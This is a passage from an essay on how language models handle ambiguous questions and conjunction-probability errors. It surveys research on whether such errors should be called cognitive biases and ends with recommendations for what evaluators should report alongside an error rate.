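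Models have tended not to point out such changes. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in films from 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the prompt asked for an answer, they almost always gave one. Even the models that most often asked for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

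That gap may overstate how often the models recognised an ambiguity without mentioning it. Many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was a tendency to answer yes. The models are also several generations old, and a prompt that asks for an answer discourages clarifying questions.

*ClarEval* (2026) describes the same behaviour in AI agents that write code. An instruction to "clean up" some data might mean several things, but an agent may delete every row with a missing value without asking. This silent assumption was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn. *ClarEval* also counts it as a failure when an agent states an assumption, such as that the data is already sorted, instead of asking.

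That standard seems too strict for a chatbot. Stating an assumption lets the reader object, and it saves a round of questions when the assumption is right. Asking a question first is better when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, as long as the question is specific. "Can you provide more details?" wouldn't help the person with the insurance policies.

Neither remedy works if the model doesn't recognise the other interpretation. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the ambiguity in a question from the part of it that a given model can recognise and answer. A model that recognises several valid interpretations can detect that choosing one leaves the user's intention unresolved, but a model that recognises only one has nothing to ask about. A model with a reasoning flaw also has no reason to ask, because it has interpreted the question correctly, and any assumption it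 states may have played no part in its answer.

A simpler safeguard for conjunctions is for the chatbot to give both probabilities and say what each one means, as in "about 20% for any fall, including 12% on the steps." This reply serves both purposes, and the reader could see the error if the second number were larger than the first. Software that reads only a single number from the reply can't use a stated assumption, so its developer has to define the event in the prompt or provide a separate field where the model can report an ambiguity.

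### Whether to call the error a bias

Psychologists and philosophers usually use "cognitive bias" to mean a systematic departure from some standard of good reasoning, so calling an error a bias assumes that the tester has chosen the right standard. The philosopher Thorstad questions that assumption in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. He counts something as a bias in a model only if it would be one in a person, and argues that several published claims of bias fail this test.

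One accusation concerned a model trained on descriptions of how pairs of drugs interact, 85% of which reported no interaction. Researchers then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and called the model biased because it didn't choose equally among the five possible labels. Thorstad replies that the model had learned which label was most common and was right to use that knowledge. Another accusation was that models writing code copied misleading lines from the prompt. Thorstad answers that their training had given them good reason to presume that everything in a prompt is relevant.

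Thorstad mentions conjunction errors only in a footnote, as another proposed example of bias. But the presumption of relevance applies easily to the Linda sketch and resembles Grice's account of conversation. The presumption can't excuse errors that persist when the prompt defines the event and rewards only accurate probabilities. Thorstad accepts that some accusations of bias will prove justified. According to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, from Vanderbilt's Robert Penn Warren Center, Thorstad is willing to treat well-evidenced biases as real and problematic.

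Thorstad also argues that if very different systems give the same odd answer, the answer is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem. This is the weakest part of the defence because the systems aren't independent, an objection critics also made to Dorst. Song, Han and Goodman's (2026) survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, traces models' biases to errors in the human text they learn from, design features that make order matter, and training on the preferences of people who are biased themselves. The first and last of these would make a model resemble people whether or not people are reasoning well.

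Song and colleagues list human-like biases among the fundamental failures of language models. They define a failure as a response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness", but in the Linda problem the first two conflict. Choosing "bank teller" follows logic but ignores the description, while choosing the conjunction does the reverse. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count when they conflict.

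In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) are willing to speak of biases, but they object to some critics' argument that a model's failures on simple tasks show that it lacks the ability in question or has no mind at all. They reply that nobody takes the conjunction fallacy to prove that people can't judge the probability of conjunctions. People can have an ability and fail to use it in certain contexts, and the same could be true of models.

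The problem with this defence is that it could excuse almost any failure of almost any ability. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count against a model. But the control system that failed to call an engineer needed the right number, and an ability the model didn't use could not supply it.

The comparison with people also depends on how closely models' errors resemble human ones. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that models' mistakes often differed from known human biases, and that one model could answer the same question in very different ways. More recent evidence suggests a closer resemblance. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems. More capable models tended to have a larger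 share of wrong answers that matched fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning, though the correlation was modest (0.36). They didn't get more problems right.

Hertwig, who disputed the meaning of "and" with Kahneman, has brought that older argument to the study of language models. In the abstract of a tutorial they taught together, *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues, 2026), he and three computer scientists object that studies of these models often confuse cognitive effects with biases and overlook the functions those effects may serve. On this view, an evaluator who shows that a sketch changes a model's answer has found an effect, and needs a further argument to call it a bias.

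Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that they would fail to learn from it if it did. The point about learning is less reassuring for models. A person who loses money on a foolish bet may avoid the next one, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations can give the same bad answer to thousands of people. Its developers may correct it later if they hear about the losses.

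### What to report beside an error rate

A single percentage can't tell a chat user, a software developer and another researcher what each needs to know, even if it rests on a very large number of responses, as the scores from Knipper and colleagues do. For the invented evaluation of 200 scenarios like Ruben's, a more useful entry than "conjunction bias: 60%" would be:

On 200 new scenarios, with one attempt each, the rate of conjunction errors was 60% with plain wording and 22% when the short statement was clarified. With unlikely additions, the rates were 20% and 15%, respectively. In separate conversations with a scoring rule, the rate was 14%, and the probability given to the conjunction was on average 2.9 percentage points below that given to the short statement.

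The drop from 60% to 22% is a reason for developers to define events explicitly. Given the 15%, some errors will probably remain after that, and the result from separate conversations shows how the model might behave when related questions arrive one at a time. Reporting a guaranteed loss per dollar staked would also show how large the inconsistencies are, as long as the evaluator lists the events, since a longer list can only raise the figure.

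The entry should also give the model's version and settings, the number of missing answers, and how often the model stated an interpretation or asked for one. An evaluator who calls the errors human-like needs to have people answer the same scenarios in the same wording. An evaluator who calls them a "bias" needs to name the standard that the answers violated and explain why it applies to that prompt. Publishing the full prompts lets readers who understand the question differently rescore the answers.
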